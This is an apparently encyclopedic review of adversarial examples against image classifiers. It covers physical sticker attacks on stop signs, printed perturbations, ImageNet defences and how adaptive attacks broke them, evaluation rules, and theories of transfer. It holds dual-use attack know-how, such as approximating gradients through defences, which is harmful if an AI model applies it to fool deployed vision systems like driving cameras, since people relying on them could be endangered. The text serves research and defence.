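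They built two classifiers themselves, one for 17 kinds of American sign and the other for German signs with American stop signs added. They photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. Then they drove towards it on a straight road at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth video frame. The table gives the share of pictures in which the classifier classified the stop sign as the chosen speed limit sign.

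| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Fixed positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-like lettering | American | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

These results are the best evidence against the claim that changing the distance defeats a physical attack, although some of the attacks succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet and 45 degrees to the side, the American classifier gave the speed limit sign a probability of 37% and the stop sign 31%.

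Eykholt and colleagues also put stickers on one microwave and one coffee mug to fool Inception v3. The network classified the microwave as a phone in 9 of 10 pictures and the mug as a cash machine in 10 of 14. They did not test the method on models whose weights they lacked, and called this an open question.

### Cropping and detectors

Eykholt and colleagues cropped each picture of a sign by hand before classifying it. Lu and colleagues focused on this in their second reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). They argued that cropping a sign neatly and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and angle before the classifier runs. A detector in a car has to find the sign itself, and it seldom places its box accurately, so the perturbation shifts around inside the box.

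Lu and colleagues ran the standard detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the published pictures and videos, and both detected the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones. As they acknowledged, this does not show that detectors are immune, because nobody had designed those stickers to fool a detector.

Eykholt and colleagues later repeated the sticker test with less careful crops that still contained most of the sign. The stickers produced the chosen speed limit less often, in 70% of cases on the American classifier and 60% on the German one, but the classifiers still failed to recognise the stop sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

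By December 2017, Eykholt and colleagues had reported that an improved version of their method worked on the YOLO detector. The sceptics Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) also built physical objects that fooled detectors, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, though their method needed large perturbations. Their earlier results are still evidence that a perturbation made for a classifier will not automatically disrupt a complete driving system.

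All these attacks require someone to alter or add an object in the scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) avoids this by putting a dotted sticker on the camera, but the attacker then needs access to it.

### How faint a printed perturbation can be

Physical attacks became a large field, and Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) reviewed 94 of them in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*. Many are easy to see because they allow changes of any size within part of the picture. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) instead returned to the 2016 printing test in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* and asked how small the perturbation could be.

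At each step of their attack, they print the current picture, photograph it and run the network on the photograph. They cannot compute a gradient through the printer and camera, so they compute it for the photograph and apply it unchanged to the file. This is crude, but iterated attacks of this kind use only the sign of each gradient value. If brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph, the sign should usually be right.

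The attack targeted PyTorch's pre-trained ResNet-50, which labelled five of six clean printed pictures correctly. The table shows how many of the six it labelled correctly from a photograph after a 12-step attack.

| L-infinity budget (brightness levels) | Ordinary attack | Attack guided by photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 4 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 8 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 16 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

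A change of four levels out of 255 is very hard to see, and in 2016 the network had recovered from most iterated perturbations of that size once Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed them. Much of the perturbations' fragility therefore came from computing the attack without accounting for the printer and camera. The single-step attack's earlier advantage in print also did not reappear, since without guidance from photographs one step did no better than 12 at any of the four budgets.

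Six pictures are too few for a reliable success rate, and the conditions favoured the attacker. Xu and colleagues knew the network's weights, made 113 printouts, and used the same printer and phone throughout. The perturbations fitted that equipment so closely that they worked less well when the network received the original files directly. With a budget of four levels, it labelled three of the six files correctly.

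## Defences tested on ImageNet

The attacks described so far targeted networks trained without defences against them. From 2016, researchers tried to build ImageNet classifiers that resist adversarial examples. Most of the defences they published failed once someone designed an attack for them. The main exception is adversarial training, which took several more years to work well on ImageNet.

### Training against the worst perturbation

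Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after an attacker has changed each picture as harmfully as the budget allows:

minimise over the weights θ: the average over training pictures x of [the maximum over perturbations δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of loss(θ, x + δ, correct label)]

Adversarial training uses a white-box attack on the current network to find the perturbation that maximises the loss, then adjusts the weights to minimise that loss. Suppose one set of weights gives a picture a loss of 0.1, but some perturbation within the budget raises it to 5. Another set gives a loss of 0.4, and no perturbation within the budget raises it above 0.9. Ordinary training favours the first set because its loss on the original picture is lower, while adversarial training favours the second because its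 worst-case loss is lower.

Aleksander Madry and colleagues popularised this formula in 2017, though Szegedy and Goodfellow had already trained small networks on adversarial examples. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so training uses whatever perturbation an attack finds. A one-step attack is tempting because each extra step adds another pass through the network to every round of training.

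Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3 on batches in which half the pictures were adversarial, each made with a single step towards the label the network rated least likely. They chose the limit on the change to each pixel at random between 0 and 16 brightness levels, because a network trained with one fixed limit resisted only attacks made with that limit. The table gives top-1 accuracy at a limit of 16.

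| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step, least likely label | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterated | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterated, least likely label | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The defence reduced accuracy on unmodified images by less than one percentage point and nearly eliminated the effect of the one-step attack, but it did almost nothing against iterated attacks. Training on iterated examples didn't help either. Kurakin and colleagues still saw some protection against black-box attackers, because iterated examples transferred poorly. Of the least-likely-label examples that fooled one Inception v3, only 13% to 15% fooled a separately trained copy.

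Kurakin and colleagues also found that such a test can mislead. When they trained and tested with the fast gradient sign method, the network got 76.6% of unaltered pictures right and 87.0% of attacked ones, although an attack should not improve accuracy. The fast method uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and a single step produces such a predictable pattern that the network can learn to read the label from it. They called this label leaking. It disappeared when the attack took many steps or did not use the correct label. They advised testers to compute the perturbation from the label the network predicts instead.

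### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation had stopped attacks by making the gradient useless to attackers, but the adversarial examples still existed. This is called gradient masking. For example, a classifier might take a single number x and label it A below 0.5 and B above. An attacker who starts at x = 0.45 and may change x by up to 0.1 can reach label B.

- If the probability of B rises smoothly with x, the loss for A slopes upwards at 0.45. The attacker raises x to 0.55 and gets B.
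- If the classifier first rounds x to 0 or 1, its output is flat on both sides of 0.5. The slope at 0.45 is zero and gives the attacker no direction, but 0.55 still gets B.
- If the loss has a small dent, so that it falls between 0.44 and 0.46 and rises everywhere else, the slope at 0.45 points the wrong way. A full step takes the attacker to 0.35, further from the boundary.

All three classifiers have their boundary at 0.5, so an attack computed on the smooth one, which arrives at 0.55, also fools the other two. The attacker can also escape the dent with a random jump of 0.02, to either 0.43 or 0.47. The slope is correct again at both points, and the remaining budget of 0.08 is enough to cross 0.5.

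Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, tried both remedies on the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 2016. Their version of the random jump uses half the budget to move every pixel value up or down at random and the other half for a gradient step. The table gives the share of 10,000 pictures that each network misclassified at a budget of about 16. Both networks misclassified 22.0% of unaltered pictures.

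| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random jump, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

Attacks on the ordinary network worked better when the attacker had its weights. But an attack transferred from Inception v4 did more damage to the defended network than the same attack computed on that network itself. A random first step was also more useful against the defended network than a first step along the gradient. Much of the apparent robustness therefore came from a local distortion of the loss surface around each image, and it did not hold against black-box attackers as hoped.

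Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to the training objective. The network's weights affect both the loss and the attack that is supposed to maximise it, so training can lower the loss by weakening the attack. They compared this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

Tramèr and colleagues' solution, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the adversarial examples from other networks whose weights are fixed, so the network being trained cannot weaken those attacks. The adversarial examples for each batch came from either the network itself or one of two or three pre-trained networks, such as Inception v3 and a ResNet. The researchers then tested the trained network with attacks transferred from three networks that had not been used in training.

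| Inception-ResNet-v2, share misclassified | Unaltered pictures | White-box, one step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| One-step adversarial training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The ensemble method slightly reduced white-box robustness but improved robustness to transferred attacks by a larger amount. It still offered no meaningful protection against a multi-step attack by someone who had the model's weights. Tramèr and colleagues considered black-box security a more realistic goal for deployed systems, and a contest that year tested defences in that setting.

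### The NIPS 2017 contest

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results of a contest that Google Brain organised for NIPS, a machine-learning conference. Teams submitted programs in three tracks: non-targeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. The organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 new pictures that fitted ImageNet's categories and that no team had seen.

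For each batch of 100 pictures, the organisers randomly picked an L-infinity limit of 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness levels and told the attack program. They reduced any larger change to fit the limit. Each program had 500 seconds per batch, and the attacks could not query the defences. An attack scored a point for each picture that fooled a defence, and a defence scored a point for each picture it labelled correctly. The final round had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

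Attackers and defenders relied on the same public networks. Tramèr and colleagues released the weights of their Inception-ResNet-v2 after it came first in the opening practice round with 95.3%. Most of the top defences in the final round were built on this network, but its release also let attackers compute perturbations on it directly. On its own, the network scored only 77.3% in the final.

The table compares this defence's result with those of four others. The last column gives each defence's lowest accuracy against any single attack.

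| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained denoiser in front of four networks | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding, then the released network | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Median filter, then several adversarially trained networks | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| Random changes to the picture, then the released network | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Released network alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

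Dong's team, from Tsinghua University, won the defence track as well as both attack tracks. Its defence used a second network to estimate the perturbation and subtract it before classification. The team trained this denoiser on 20,000 ImageNet pictures altered by various attacks. The goal of the training was to make a classifier's later layers respond to the denoised picture as they had to the original, rather than to restore the original pixels. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the final entry put one denoiser in front of each of four pre-trained networks and averaged their scores.

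Dong and colleagues' non-targeted momentum attack fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 34.6% for the one-step baseline attack that the organisers supplied. The team's attack used eight source models, four adversarially trained and four ordinary.

The winning targeted attack produced the chosen label 40.2% of the time. This is far higher than the targeted transfer rates in earlier work, but for many defences the attack was close to white-box. The team had seen no transfer in its own targeted experiments, so it attacked the public networks that it expected defenders to use. Every targeted attack in the contest failed completely against at least one defence.

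The averages are a poor guide to security, because a real attacker would use the most effective method, not a random entry from the contest. When each defence is judged by the attack that worked best against it, the winner is among the weaker ones in the table, and the best entry classified barely half the images correctly. The ranking was also soon out of date. In March 2018 Xie and colleagues tested their combination of momentum and random resizing on the top three defences and three baseline networks. It succeeded 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for the attack that had won the contest.

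### Nine defences from one conference

The contest kept the defences hidden from the attackers. Many papers made the stronger claim that their defence worked even if the attacker knew everything about it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine such defences accepted at ICLR 2018. Seven depended on gradient masking, and they broke six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets the original papers had set.

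Two of the nine had claimed robustness on ImageNet. Chuan Guo and colleagues altered each picture before classifying it, for example by compressing it, deleting random pixels and filling them in again, or rebuilding it from small patches of clean photographs. Their strongest versions kept more than 60% accuracy under attack. Steps like these either have no usable gradient or give a different one on every run.

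Athalye and colleagues got around the missing gradient with a simple approximation. These steps are meant to leave a picture looking roughly the same, so the attack runs the defence as usual on the way forwards and ignores it on the way back:

gradient of the defended network at x ≈ gradient of the classifier at g(x)

Suppose a defence prepares the picture by rounding a pixel value of 0.44 to 0.4. The slope of the rounding is zero, so the attacker computes the classifier's slope at 0.4 and uses it to change the 0.44. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. For the random defences, the attackers averaged the gradient over many runs, using the expectation over transformation method that had produced the 3D-printed turtle. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest of Guo's defences, at the smallest budget his group had considered, and the classifier gave the label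 the attackers had chosen every time.

The other ImageNet defence was the random resizing and padding that had come second in the contest. Its inventors had tested it against attacks computed on a small fixed set of resizings, and accuracy was 32.8%. They had dismissed a wider attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out that attack by drawing new random resizings at each step. Accuracy fell to 0% when the attack could change each pixel by up to about 8 brightness levels. They counted a picture as fooling the network only if it did so in all ten runs.

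The two defences without masked gradients were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness claimed for either. Madry's, the stronger of the two, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10's small images at a budget of about 8, but nobody had yet shown that it worked on ImageNet.

### Adversarial logit pairing

A month later Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reported that it did, up to a point. They trained Inception v3 with Madry's attack, projected gradient descent, which is the iterated method started from a random point within the budget. They then added a penalty of their own, which grows with the distance between the network's raw scores, or logits, for a picture and those for its adversarial copy:

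total loss = adversarial training loss + λ · average distance between logits(x) and logits(x + δ)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network only to give both pictures the same label, whereas the penalty also trains it to treat them as nearly the same picture.

The results were far better than any earlier results on ImageNet. The table gives top-1 accuracy under the strongest of several white-box targeted attacks, with a perturbation budget of 16.

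| Training method | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 1.3% |
| One-step adversarial training | 1.5% |
| Projected gradient descent | 3.9% |
| Projected gradient descent with logit pairing | 27.9% |

Kannan and colleagues also used their new network as the source model for attacks on an Inception v3 trained with ensemble adversarial training. The Inception v3's accuracy under transferred attacks fell from 66.6% to 47.1%, so its earlier score had depended on which networks the attacks came from.

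Kannan and colleagues had tested adversarial logit pairing against attacks of at most ten steps. In July 2018, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye published *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, for which they downloaded the networks Kannan and colleagues had released. They ran the accompanying test code with 100 steps instead of the default 20, and accuracy dropped sharply. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy was 0.6% and the attack produced its target label 98.6% of the time. Logit pairing had made the loss around each picture bumpier, so attacks needed more steps, but they still succeeded with perturbations of about the same size as they needed without it.

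Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released networks but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from other networks, which they had not released. The networks that failed were ResNets, whereas the paper describes an Inception v3. This test therefore did not directly refute the 27.9% figure, but an attack limited to ten steps is too weak to support it.

### What a test must do to count as evidence

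A failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness, so a defender without a mathematical proof has to show that a serious attempt to break the defence has failed. Athalye and colleagues drew up rules for such an attempt, and most of the defences that failed on ImageNet had been tested in ways that broke at least one rule.

A claim that a defence works has to be specific enough to refute. It should specify the norm, the perturbation budget and what the attacker knows, and it should not assume that the attacker stops after a few steps. Ideally the defender also publishes the code and weights. The attack used to test the claim has to be adaptive, meaning designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. Guo's defences and the random resizing withstood attacks that were not well adapted to them.

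Several warning signs suggest that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

- a single step does better than many steps;
- a transferred attack does better than a white-box one;
- random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient finds none;
- a larger budget does not make the attack more successful;
- some pictures survive even when the budget is unlimited.

The last of these is decisive, because an attacker who may change a picture without limit can replace it with a different one.

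A defence should count as successful on a picture only if it withstands every attack tried. If two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the pictures, the defence has 50% accuracy against either one, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every picture. Defenders should also test non-targeted attacks, because avoiding every wrong label is harder than avoiding a single target label. Kannan and colleagues reported only targeted results on ImageNet, following a recommendation that Athalye and colleagues had meant for attackers.

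Carlini and colleagues turned advice of this kind into a checklist in 2019, and AutoAttack, a standard test, followed in 2020. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains, AutoAttack has fixed settings, combines four attacks, and checks automatically that they have converged. Two are versions of the iterated attack with automatic step sizes, one searches for the nearest boundary, and one, Square Attack, uses no gradients and can therefore expose masking. An unusual defence still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack as well.

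### Robustness on ImageNet now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks downloadable networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes kinds of defence that only disable gradients. Its ImageNet ranking uses an L-infinity budget of 4 brightness levels, a quarter of the budget in most of the tests above.

The best network on the leaderboard, a large vision transformer called Swin-L with a modification named MeanSparse, keeps 62.12% accuracy at that budget, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). It dates from 2024, as do the newest entries. In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) reported a similar figure, 62.3%, for an adversarially trained Swin-L on a sample of 1,000 pictures in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) had claimed the record in October 2022 with 38.61%.

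The leading network labels 78.80% of unaltered pictures correctly, so an attacker limited to changes that are very hard to see can still turn about one in five of its correct answers into wrong ones. Robustness also reduces accuracy. Bunzel found that the 30 ImageNet networks on the leaderboard were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. The best ordinary classifier in his comparison reached 91.0%.

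A network can score well at this budget and still classify images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two robust networks confidently assigned different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures made with it, which is no better than chance, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, because the pictures were made to get the two networks to disagree. On the same pictures, 17 other robust networks that were not used to make them matched individual people 67.3% of the time on average.

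## Theories of why the perturbations exist and transfer

A theory of adversarial examples has to explain why a network that labels new photographs well fails on nearly identical copies of them, and why separately trained networks often fail on the same copies. Researchers have proposed several explanations since 2013 and tested predictions from most of them, though often on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 rather than ImageNet.

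### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in small "pockets" in the space of possible images. These pockets would be so rare that a test set almost never includes an image from one, but so densely scattered that nearly every image has one close by. The researchers compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point on it.

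"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers could magnify a change in its input. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. These limits therefore allow a tiny change to a picture to become a very large one at the output, but they do not prove that such a change exists.

If adversarial examples lay in tiny pockets, an attacker would have to hit an exact spot, and a slightly longer step would miss it. Different networks would also have no obvious reason to have pockets in the same places. Szegedy and colleagues already had evidence against the second prediction, because some of their altered digits fooled networks trained on other data. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the first by changing a digit's image by increasing amounts in the direction given by the gradient's signs. Once the network's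 label became wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range of distances.

### Too much linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linearity causes adversarial examples. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train, and in a linear model with many inputs, small changes to the inputs can add up to a large change in the output. On this view, any perturbation that points partly along the gradient will work if it is large enough, so adversarial examples fill broad regions of the input space.

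The theory predicts that less linear models will resist adversarial examples better. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. The fast gradient sign method still made it misclassify 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for their ordinary network. The RBF network was much worse at recognising new digits, and deeper versions were hard to train.

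To explain transfer, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) proposed that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. A linear classifier should then make the same mistakes as a deep network. The paper tested this by computing adversarial digits on a deep network and giving them to a linear classifier and an RBF network. Among digits that fooled both models in a pair, the linear classifier gave the deep network's wrong label 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network 54.3%. However, digits are a favourable case for this theory, because even a linear classifier gets more than 90% of unaltered ones right.

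### Different gradients, similar boundaries

Liu and colleagues tested the linear explanation of transfer on their five downloaded ImageNet networks. If the networks all resembled one linear classifier, their gradients for a given picture should point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Between different networks it was close to 0, so Liu and colleagues concluded that the linear explanation does not hold on ImageNet.

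This rules out nearly identical gradients, but not slightly aligned ones. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so a cosine of 0.05 would be almost twenty times what chance produces.

The networks' decision boundaries, by contrast, matched well. Liu and colleagues took a photograph of an anemone fish and altered it by varying amounts in two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction perpendicular to it. For each of five networks, they mapped the region of altered pictures that the network still labelled correctly. The edges of these regions nearly coincided, and the regions were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. A large enough step along that gradient therefore fooled the other networks too. All three ResNets gave the same first wrong label, "orange".

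Networks can have different gradients but matching boundaries because a gradient describes a network's behavior only very close to an image, whereas the boundary lies some distance away. The map also showed that single-step targeted attacks usually fail because most target labels are absent from the region it covered, which contained at most 21 of the 1,000 labels for any network.

Unlike the other networks, VGG-16 also had a small hole of wrong labels inside the region it classified correctly. A faint perturbation that lands in such a hole fools only VGG-16, as the faintest perturbations did in Liu and colleagues' transfer tests. The idea of pockets may therefore describe some adversarial examples after all, but these maps cover only one photograph and two of its many dimensions.

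### Shared directions

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many independent directions lead to an error. The more such directions each network has, the more likely two networks are to share some. Suppose a step along the gradient raises the loss five times as much as an error requires. A direction then needs to achieve only α = 1/5 of the gradient's effect, and the largest possible number of mutually perpendicular directions that do so is

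k = 1/α² = 25

(rounded down if necessary, and never more than the number of inputs). This treats the loss as linear near the picture, so Tramèr and colleagues tested the directions on real networks that classify handwritten digits. They also tested random mixtures of the directions to see whether the space between them was adversarial too.

| Pair of networks | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target | Random mixtures that fool the source | Random mixtures that fool the target |
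|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The 25 shared directions that the paper emphasises come from the simpler networks. The convolutional networks, which are closer in design to ImageNet classifiers, shared only about two on average.

Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between two networks' decision boundaries. In the adversarial direction, a digit was on average an L2 distance of 1.64 from the source network's boundary, and the target network's boundary was 0.32 from the source's. Adversarial training of the target increased this gap to 0.63, but a perturbation of 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27 was still enough to cross both boundaries, well within the L2 limit of 5.

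"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" (2017) showed that transfer is not inevitable. It presented a modified set of digits on which a linear and a quadratic classifier were both vulnerable, but adversarial examples did not transfer between them.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) found broad adversarial regions in larger networks. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, the researchers searched for up to 50 perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close, then tried random directions between them. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, which is hard to reconcile with isolated pockets of adversarial examples. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter.

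### Geometry in many dimensions

On a more pessimistic theory, even a small error rate puts an error near almost every input. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied an artificial task in which a network must tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger sphere with the same center. Their networks made no mistakes on millions of random points, but an attacker could still find errors close to typical points.

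On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest misclassified point is at most about z/√n, where z depends on the error rate. z is about 2.33 for an error rate of 1% and 4.75 for one in a million.

- With 1% errors in 500 dimensions, the distance is at most about 0.10, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart.
- With one error in a million, it is at most about 0.21, so a ten-thousandfold improvement in accuracy only doubles the limit.
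- With 1% errors in 150,528 dimensions, it is at most about 0.006.

The theory predicts that a classifier can be robust only if it makes almost no errors. Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, however, so this limit does not apply to them directly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) points out that adversarial training produces reasonably robust classifiers on standard data sets, which geometry alone cannot explain. The limit also does not explain why different networks make errors in the same places.

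### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues looked for the explanation in the data rather than the network. Ordinary training adjusts a network only for accuracy, so the network will use any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice. An attacker can add the faint patterns of another category without changing what people see in the image.

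They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they measure

usefulness = average of y · f(x)

usefulness under attack = average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) that an allowed perturbation δ can produce

Suppose two features always equal +1 or −1. One detects ears and matches the label in 90% of pictures, and the other detects a faint pattern and matches the label in 95%. Their usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so ordinary training favours the faint pattern. If an attacker can shift the ear detector by only 0.1 but the pattern detector by 2, their usefulness falls to 0.7 and −1.1, and the pattern now points to the wrong category. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature useful but non-robust.

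Their main experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations really contain such features:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled pictures.
2. Choose a wrong label for each training picture, and perturb the picture slightly so that the network gives that label.
3. Replace the correct label with the wrong one. A picture may now look like a dog but carry the label "cat".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures alone.
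5. Test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

In one version they chose the wrong labels at random, and in the other they gave every picture the label of the category after its own. They used CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet with nine broad categories, such as dogs, birds and insects. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test pictures.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
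|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, wrong labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. If dogs always carry the label "cat", a network that learns from the visible dog will label ordinary dogs "cat". A network that labels real cats correctly must have learned what a cat is from the perturbations, so the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats. If they had been only meaningless quirks of the first network, the second network could not have learned anything about real photographs from them.

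This would also explain transfer, because networks trained on similar data should find many of the same faint patterns, and a perturbation that changes those patterns will fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on CIFAR-10 pictures with perturbations computed using a ResNet-50. Attacks from the ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the perturbations.

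Relying on a fragile pattern can be the most accurate way to classify unaltered pictures. Ilyas and colleagues showed this for two classes with Gaussian distributions centred on opposite means. If the measurements vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its mean in one class divided by its variance.

- Measurement A has centres at +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so its weight is 1.
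- Measurement B has centres at +0.1 and −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so its weight is 0.1 ÷ 0.0025 = 40.

An input at the positive centre has A = 1 and B = 0.1. With weights of 1 on A and 40 on B, its score is 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. Lowering A by 0.2 reduces the score to 4.8, but lowering B by 0.2 reduces it to −3 and changes the label. The large weight on B is correct because B separates the categories twice as well as A relative to their spreads. Adversarial training has the same effect as assuming more variance in every measurement. It sharply reduces B's weight, which makes the classifier more robust but somewhat less accurate.

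If fragile patterns in the data cause the vulnerability, removing them should reduce it. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training pictures to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. A new network trained normally on these pictures kept 48.2% accuracy under a weak attack, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the originals and 82.5% for an adversarially trained one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a stronger attack, and the new network's accuracy fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. The paper found that the new network again used fragile patterns, so rebuilding the pictures had not removed them all.

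### Some perturbations are plain bugs

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations that fool one network without using features that others share. At each step his attack pushed the target network towards the wrong label while pushing ten other networks towards the correct one. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment on CIFAR-10. The table gives his results for L2 attacks.

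| Perturbations | Target label on the attacked network | Target label on a new network | Accuracy after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary iterated attack | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

His perturbations did not transfer, and a new network trained on the perturbed images did not learn the real categories from them. It learned from the visible objects and gave the shifted label 70.8% of the time.

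Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile even when the data contain no fragile patterns. The task was to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, with some noise added and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can solve this task robustly, and a ResNet-18 was also robust early in training. Once the ResNet-18 had memorised the wrong labels, however, a change of 0.01 per pixel value flipped almost every answer.

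In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh tested another possible explanation, that the perturbations contained faint traces of features people see. A simple model limited to robust features reached 23.5% in the version with random labels, more than twice the 10% expected by chance, but only 6.81% with the fixed rule. The fixed-rule results are therefore more reliable evidence for non-robust features.

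Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the experiment needs perturbations. He had a partly trained network label the CIFAR-10 training pictures and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on those unaltered pictures, with the wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. He concluded that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the new network picks up the old one's useful features, in line with their theory. Nakkiran's labels also came from a trained network's answers, yet a network trained on them learned almost nothing about the real categories, so matching a network's answers is not enough for labels to teach those categories.

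Engstrom and colleagues also said they had claimed only that fixing bugs will not remove the vulnerability while networks still rely on fragile patterns, not that all adversarial examples come from features. Nakkiran's results are consistent with this, and they strengthen the explanation of transfer because the perturbations without useful features were the ones that failed to transfer.

Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is by attacking a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and checking whether each successful perturbation also affected four copies trained from different random starting points. With a budget of 3 brightness levels, 39.6% of the perturbations barely changed the copies' output, which suggests they were bugs. With a budget of 8, that share fell to 0.2%. The bugs were also easy to disrupt. When they deliberately made perturbations that would not transfer, then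 randomly cropped, rotated or recoloured the pictures, the network gave the correct label again 85.7% of the time, compared with 4.5% for ordinary perturbations.

### How foreign the features are

The features networks use may be less alien than the mislabelled pictures suggest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

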